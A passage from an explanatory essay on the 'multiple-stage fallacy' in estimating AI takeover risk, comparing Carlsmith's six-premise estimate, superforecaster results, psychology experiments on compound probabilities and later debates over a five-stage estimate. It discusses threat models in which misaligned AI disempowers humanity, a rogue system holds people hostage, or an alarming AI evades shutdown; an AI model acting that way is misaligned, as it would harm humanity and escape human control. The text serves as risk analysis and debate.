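| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

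After discussion, the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps and far more optimistic about the last three. They thought people would probably be able to build APS systems, would want to, and would find safe ones much harder to build. But they doubted that the resulting failures would be enormous or permanent.

The product of the median step probabilities can differ from the median of the individual forecasters' products, so the gap between the 0.2% product and the 1% overall estimate doesn't show that the steps lowered the answer by a factor of five. Suppose three forecasters answer two steps with 20% and 90%, 90% and 20%, and 20% and 20%. The median for each step is 20%, which gives a product of 4%, but the three individual products are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%, even though no forecaster has made a mistake. In the superforecasters'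 first round, the product was higher than the median total, at 0.9% compared with 0.3%.

Carlsmith reports that the survey included a question meant to detect the multiple-stage fallacy. The question's text included a reference to Soares, some people's worry that the structure "biases towards lower numbers", and two possible causes, poor conditioning and a reluctance to give extreme probabilities. Forecasters then had to say whether the product of their step probabilities differed significantly from the probability they would have given the same event directly, and in which direction.

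The published table of results doesn't include the answers to this question. It would have been a weak test anyway, because it came at the end of the survey, after forecasters had thought through every step, and they could tell from it which direction of error people suspected. A forecaster who had just calculated 0.3% would have had to guess what she would have said before working through the steps.

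The table does give each person's steps and total, so we can make a similar comparison for the first round. For 13 of the 21, the total is very close to the product of the steps. Three gave clearly higher totals, and one gave a lower total, 12% where the steps multiply to 16%. The other four can't be compared cleanly. One forecaster skipped a step, one gave the total only as "less than 1%", and one wrote "20% or around 0%". The fourth answered twice, using two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged the two sets of answers.

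The largest gaps look like confusion about the questions. One expert's steps multiply to 0.007%, but they gave a total of 5%. Another's multiply to 0.4%, with a total of 15%. Both totals match the forecaster's answer for disempowerment. They may have given the chance of disempowerment without assuming the earlier steps, and then repeated it as the overall risk. If so, multiplying their answers counts the earlier steps twice, and this rather than timidity makes the product far too low. The third forecaster, whose steps multiply to 2.8% and who gave a total of 5%, is a more plausible case of the gap Garfinkel described.

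The superforecasters also answered a shorter set of questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their medians were 12% for AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. If AGI exists by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that losing control of it will cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives 2.4%, more than twice their estimate from Carlsmith's premises. Soares would predict a higher estimate from a shorter list, but the AGI question also allows 130 more years for the catastrophe, and multiplying medians is no more reliable here than above. The superforecasters also gave 80% for APS systems by 2070 and 40% for AGI, which seem hard to reconcile. Carlsmith noted that the definitions differ enough to make the two compatible, though he wondered whether they justified so large a gap.

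Carlsmith lowered his estimate of the risk slightly after seeing the results. The written arguments had not changed his mind much, and he was unsure how much to trust superforecasters on long-range questions, where they have less of a track record. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people think the risk is lower than he does. He compared himself to the experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise in which they and superforecasters argued at length and still disagreed.

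Carlsmith accepted that the superforecasters' lower numbers should make him less confident, since higher ones would have made him more confident, although he had expected theirs to be lower. He also acknowledged that forecasters may be most skilled at weighing considerations everyone already knows, and that their written reasons might not show this skill. His failure to find a persuasive new argument in the reviews is therefore only a limited reason to ignore the numbers.

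Carlsmith was least inclined to defer to the superforecasters on the last step, because whether human disempowerment would be a catastrophe is largely an ethical question. They gave this step 40%, and he gave it 95%. Aschenbrenner had given it 50%, partly because he thought the AI systems' values might turn out better than ours, and Tarsney thought that in some cases humans might have been wrong not to hand over power. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% with Carlsmith's 95% raises the product of their medians from 0.2% to only 0.5%. Most of the remaining gap comes from the steps on high-impact failures and disempowerment, where Carlsmith's figures are 2.6 and 8 times theirs.

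## Does estimating in steps lower the answer? Experiments and later cases

Nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe, so the reviewers' answers can't show whether using six steps made their totals too low. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied similar problems using questions with known answers. Some of their results support Soares and others support Carlsmith, partly because people can make two errors. They tend to overestimate the probability of a chain of events when they judge it as a whole, but when they estimate each link and multiply, they get too low a figure if they give likely links only middling probabilities, as Soares suspected Carlsmith of doing.

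### Judging a whole chain at a glance

In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. Their choices implied that they overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. In both cases, the implied estimate was too close to the probability of a single event.

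For example, six independent events with a 90% chance each will all happen 53% of the time, but someone with this bias will give a figure nearer 90%. If each event has a 10% chance, at least one will happen 47% of the time, and the same person will give a figure nearer 10%.

If a takeover requires all six of Carlsmith's premises, the bias makes the whole story sound too likely, and multiplying corrects it. That fits Gregory Lewis's experience that breaking a dramatic event into steps usually lowers a forecaster's estimate. It could also explain why Garfinkel expected a couple of percent when his steps multiplied to 0.4%. But Soares can explain that result equally well by saying that Garfinkel's probabilities for the steps were too low. Both errors leave the direct guess above the product, so we can't tell from the gap which figure to correct.

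If any one of many developers could cause a catastrophe, the experiment supports Lifland's worry that people who judge the danger at a glance will underestimate it. They will also overestimate humanity's chances if survival requires everything on Soares's list. Which way the bias pushes an estimate of AI risk therefore depends on how many things a catastrophe requires, and Carlsmith and Soares disagree about that.

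### Whether people avoid extreme answers

Soares's complaint assumes that people are reluctant to give very high probabilities, but on some questions they give them far too readily. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes experiments in which people chose the more common of two causes of death and then stated the odds that they were right. In another experiment, people did the same with general-knowledge questions, such as which of two magazines had the larger circulation.

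| Odds people gave | Probability those odds imply | Correct on causes of death (66 people) | Correct on general knowledge (42 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 71% | 76% |
| 10 to 1 | 91% | 66% | 74% |
| 20 to 1 | 95% | 72% | 85% |
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% | 80% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 81% | 88% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | over 99.99% | 90% | 94% |

When people gave odds of 3 to 1, they were about as accurate as they claimed. At higher odds, their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy. Thirty percent of those judging causes of death gave odds above 50 to 1 that homicides were more common than suicides, which is false. A 20-minute lecture on probability and odds reduced overconfidence only somewhat.

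This is a problem for anyone who reaches a high total by answering 95% at every step. Six answers of 95% multiply to 73.5%. If claims made with that much confidence come true only 72% to 85% of the time, as in the table, the product should be between 14% and 38%. Soares's answers to the six-premise version average about 94% and multiply to 69%.

Very low answers are just as suspect. People who gave odds of 1,000 to 1 were wrong 12% to 19% of the time, and Thorstad gave step 3 a probability of 0.1%, or odds of about 1,000 to 1 against.

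Soares and Thorstad had both thought about their questions for much longer than someone choosing between two causes of death, but expertise doesn't reliably prevent overconfidence. Slovic and colleagues cite a study in which seven internationally known engineers estimated how high an embankment could be built before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the correct height, and none of the ranges contained it.

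These results show that Soares can't assume people are generally reluctant to give extreme answers. They don't rule out that some people are too timid about AI, because a reviewer who writes 95% beside "permanent disempowerment" may worry about looking foolish, whereas a person answering a trivia question has little to lose by being sure.

### Causes that a list leaves out

Carlsmith allowed only one or two percentage points for catastrophes in which one of his premises is false. An experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gives some reason to think such allowances are too small. In *Fault Trees*, they studied the diagrams engineers use to organise what could go wrong in a system, using the example of a car that won't start.

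One group of students saw a diagram with six kinds of cause (the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine trouble and mischief) and a seventh branch for "all other problems". Two more groups saw diagrams that left out three of the six kinds. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. The missing causes belonged under "all other problems", so the groups with shortened diagrams should have assigned correspondingly more failures to that branch.

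| Who saw a shortened diagram | Share they gave to "all other problems" | Share implied by the group with the full diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Students, with starting, ignition and mischief removed | 14% | 47% |
| Students, with battery, fuel and other engine trouble removed | 23% | 61% |
| Car mechanics, with starting, ignition and mischief removed | 22% | 44% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students to what was missing. That seems slightly harsh, because the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share to "all other problems", while students given the same shortened diagram moved only 16%. Still, the mechanics overlooked more than half of what the researchers had removed, and the removed causes included the ignition.

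Carlsmith's extra one or two percentage points make up 16% to 28% of his adjusted total. If catastrophes outside his premises account for 47% or 61% of the risk, as the causes missing from the students' diagrams did, his 5.1% implies a total of about 10% or 13%. That would move his estimate substantially toward Soares's, but leave it far below 77%. This is only an analogy, since Carlsmith wrote his own list and looked for gaps in it, while the students and mechanics worked from a diagram from which someone else had removed causes.

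A list of what humanity needs to survive can mislead people in the same way. Someone reading Soares's sixteen requirements will find it hard to keep in mind the ways humanity could survive without meeting one of them, just as the students forgot about the ignition. She will then underestimate the chance of survival if a requirement is missed. The experiment is a reason to doubt that either list is complete.

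It is less clear why people overlook missing causes. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations: people may not think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. Any of these could affect someone reading a long and careful report on AI.

In a second experiment by Fischhoff and his co-authors, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought it less likely that a car would fail to start at all. *Support Theory* (1994), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, generalizes this finding. An event seems more probable when its description names the different ways it could happen, and less probable when the alternatives are described in more detail. People give a higher estimate for death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural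 causes" than for death from "natural causes", although the two phrases cover the same deaths.

Tversky and Koehler tested whether people treat the named causes as a hint from the researcher. They asked each person to take the last digit of their phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Nobody could mistake a random digit for a hint, but the average estimates still added up to more than 100%. Physicians judging an emergency patient's case made the same kind of error.

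Carlsmith's six premises must all be true for a catastrophe to happen. They aren't alternative ways for it to happen, so these results don't predict that spelling them out will raise or lower anyone's estimate. The results apply better to two other lists. His positive version names six ways for humanity to escape, any one of which is enough, so it might make survival seem too likely. Soares's 2022 post might make ruin seem too likely, because it names many separate routes to it.

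Tversky and Koehler also found that when there are only two possibilities, people's probabilities for them add up to about 100%. That makes it less surprising that Carlsmith's positive and negative versions agreed. Turning each premise into its denial guards against an effect of wording that may be small. The experiments also show only that different descriptions produce inconsistent answers, not which description produces the more accurate one.

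### When splitting a question improves the answer

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) measured how accurate people's estimates were. They gave 280 people questions with answers in almanacs, such as how many car accidents happen in the United States each year. They randomly assigned some people to estimate the answer directly and the rest to estimate several component figures, which the researchers then multiplied. The table gives the typical error as a factor, so 10 means an answer was ten times too high or too low.

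| Question | Typical error, direct estimate | Typical error, estimated in parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the United States in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the United States per year | 4.9 | 47 |

Estimating in parts helped with five of the six questions whose answers were in the millions or billions, where people's direct guesses were far off. It made estimates worse for three of the four questions with small answers. On the question about Argentine immigrants, for example, people were as unsure about each part as about the answer itself, and their errors on the parts did not cancel out.

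MacGregor and Armstrong recommend splitting a question only if the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and errors on the parts don't all tend in the same direction. Multiplying two estimates that are each 20% too high gives an answer that is 44% too high. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a later review by MacGregor, repeats the warning that multiplication is especially sensitive to such errors.

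Carlsmith's argument meets some of these conditions better than others. The probability of a takeover is hard to estimate, and the timelines step is probably easier, since forecasters have studied timelines for years. It is much less clear that anyone finds permanent disempowerment easier to judge than the overall risk, and Garfinkel did not know exactly what the term covered.

Errors on several steps could also easily be in the same direction. A reader who thinks too well of AI developers and governments will probably set steps 3, 4 and 5 too low. If Carlsmith's figures for those three steps are each four-fifths of what they should be, the correct total is 10% rather than 5.1%. A reader who thinks too badly of these institutions will make the opposite mistake, and her total will be too high by a similar factor.

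MacGregor and Armstrong also mention an experiment relevant to Soares's proposal to compare a list of failures with a list of requirements. MacGregor and Sarah Lichtenstein had people estimate the same quantity by two methods and then settle on one answer. Most chose something between the two, as if averaging them. Someone who got a 5% risk from Carlsmith's list and 77.5% from Soares's example might likewise settle on 41%. The comparison is useful only if she goes back to the steps to find out which figure was wrong and why.

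None of these experiments tests what Soares thought people do worst, which is imagining that something surprising has happened and then judging the next step in that changed world. The number of immigrants from Argentina doesn't depend on whether some earlier step came true. To test his complaint, researchers would need chains of real events, each depending on the last, and enough cases to measure how often the whole chain occurs. Good Judgment's survey question about the fallacy was closer to the subject, but forecasters gave only their own opinion of their answers.

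### What "strong incentives" means

The steps in an argument about AI can be much less clear in meaning than the experimenters' questions were. In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, one commenter criticized Carlsmith's 5% estimate because it allowed only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. By 2025 several large companies were openly trying to do so, which made the 80% look absurdly low.

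Another commenter replied with quotations from the report. Carlsmith's step is that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems if they are feasible. Somebody might try to build such a system without strong incentives, and an AI agent might lack the strategic awareness that the definition of an APS system requires. The first commenter accepted the correction.

The commenter who made the correction would have given the step about 90%, and on further thought perhaps 95%. The remaining doubt was that some other kind of AI might be more useful when APS systems become feasible. For instance, companies might do perfectly well with systems that don't accurately understand how to gain power over people.

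A third participant could hardly imagine a definition of "strong incentives" that the world didn't already meet, and offered to bet on it, suggesting annual spending above $1 billion as the test. The second commenter had meant something much larger, and thought people would very probably already pay over $50 billion for a strong APS system. But the 90% figure was about incentives when such systems become feasible, so present demand didn't settle the question. One of them complained that a quick search of the report found little about what would count as a strong incentive.

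So two well-informed people could agree almost entirely about the state of the AI industry and still give this step different numbers. Their choice has a limited effect on the total. Carlsmith's total of 5.1% would have been 5.8% if he had answered 90% for this step, and 6.4% if he had answered 100%.

The wording matters more for the chance of takeover when the step is false. If nobody tries to build agentic AI, takeover is nearly impossible, and an estimator can ignore those futures. But somebody may still build a dangerous system if people only lack strong incentives to build systems that meet Carlsmith's exact definition. The second commenter, who defended the report against the misquotation, also made this point and agreed for that reason that the report commits the multiple-stage fallacy.

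A strict definition therefore lowers the probability of a step but leaves more catastrophes off the list. Carlsmith's 80% excludes the 13% of all futures in which APS systems are feasible but the incentives to build them are weak. If catastrophe were as likely in those futures as in the ones with strong incentives, they would add 1.3 percentage points, bringing the total to 6.4%, the same as if he had given the step 100%. An estimator can define the step either way, but a strict definition gives too low an answer if the estimator then forgets the excluded futures. Carlsmith's extra one or two points would cover the difference here, but they would leave little or nothing for other catastrophes he might have missed.

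### Five stages and an estimate of 2.6%

Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to the general public in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog answered it in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, which uses a list of stages much like Carlsmith's. He named five ways that humanity might escape and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had failed:

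- Nobody ever builds artificial superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training produces AI that isn't catastrophically misaligned (70%).
- If it doesn't, more sophisticated alignment methods work (70%).
- If they don't, the AI does something alarming before it is fully capable, and people shut it down (60%).
- If they don't, it turns out to be unable to kill or disempower everyone (20%).

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. That is about half of Carlsmith's figure, although the blogger set no deadline and Carlsmith's estimate only runs to 2070. The blogger called a risk of that size insane and wanted the world to do much more about it.

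He also expected to be accused of the multiple-stage fallacy. He agreed that people can make this error, but said he had made every figure conditional on the failure of the others. He added that people often make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. He thought Silver's forecast was different because if Trump passed three stages, he would very likely pass the rest. With AI, he didn't think failures at several stages made failure at the others close to certain.

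Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that a person can state that a probability is conditional without having adjusted it enough. He objected especially to the blogger's suggestion of taking the "outside view" on each step, which means relying on how such claims usually turn out instead of on the details of the case. Harms thought this made no sense once someone was picturing a future in which several specific things had already gone wrong.

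Harms gave an example in which humanity has to survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. Someone who knows nothing special about 2093 might think a 99% chance of survival is reasonable for that year. Using 99% for every year gives a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. Splitting the question makes the risk look too high here because every step is a requirement for survival, not for catastrophe. The example is therefore as much a warning about long lists of requirements as about the blogger's stages.

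Harms also named dangers that the five stages might miss:

- Someone could use an obedient AI to commit an atrocity. (The blogger had considered this separately and gave it 8%.)
- One rogue system could hold humanity hostage with a weapon, even if nearly all the others were aligned.
- Humanity could gradually lose out to AI without any single act of takeover.
- Something could go wrong that nobody has thought of.

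The concern about the rogue system is the same as Lifland's worry about many developers. The blogger's second stage, in a paraphrase he accepted, is that the large majority of capable AI systems will be aligned, so that no existential threat remains. Someone judging that stage may think mainly about the majority, but it also requires that the exceptions pose no existential threat.

Harms's best point is about the fourth stage. For a warning to save humanity, the AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. The blogger had himself written that five events with an 80% chance each will all happen only about a third of the time. Harms applied the same calculation to this stage, which would lower its chance of success from 60% to 33%.

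A commenter objected that Harms had the logic backwards, because if doom requires many things to go wrong, safety requires only one of them to go right. This is correct about the five stages, but it doesn't answer Harms, who was looking inside one stage. Humanity may need only one of its protections to work, but several things must go right for any one protection to work. In that case, the Soares and Carlsmith lists can both be partly right.

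People also disagreed about the wording of the second stage. The blogger said that ordinary training would probably work if companies did enough RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards the answers that people rate highly). Harms replied that there was less than a 70% chance that developers would make meaningful use of RLHF in building superintelligence. Another commenter pointed out that the blogger had defined the stage by "roughly the methods we're currently using" and had used RLHF as shorthand for all of them. Harms conceded that much of his section might fail if this was right. Someone else thought the blogger's usage was inconsistent.

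The two readings also affect the third stage. If the second covers only RLHF, its failure leaves many other methods to try. If it covers everything developers now do, its failure means that alignment is harder than most of them hoped, and 70% for the next set of methods looks generous. Changing the figures one after another shows how much depends on this:

| Change to the blogger's figures | Risk |
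|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| People shut down a dangerous AI 33% of the time, not 60% | 4.4% |
| Better methods work 30% of the time after ordinary ones fail, not 70% | 6.0% |
| Both of these changes | 10% |
| Both, and ordinary methods work 30% of the time, not 70% | 24% |

Even if nobody ever shut down a dangerous AI, the blogger's other figures would imply a risk of only 6.5%. Harms's argument about warnings is good, but most of the blogger's optimism comes from the two alignment stages, which together give humanity a 91% chance of avoiding catastrophic misalignment if it builds superintelligence. As evidence for this, he had written that existing models are nice and friendly, but in conversation with Harms he agreed that the real reason they had seemed safe was that they weren't very agentic.
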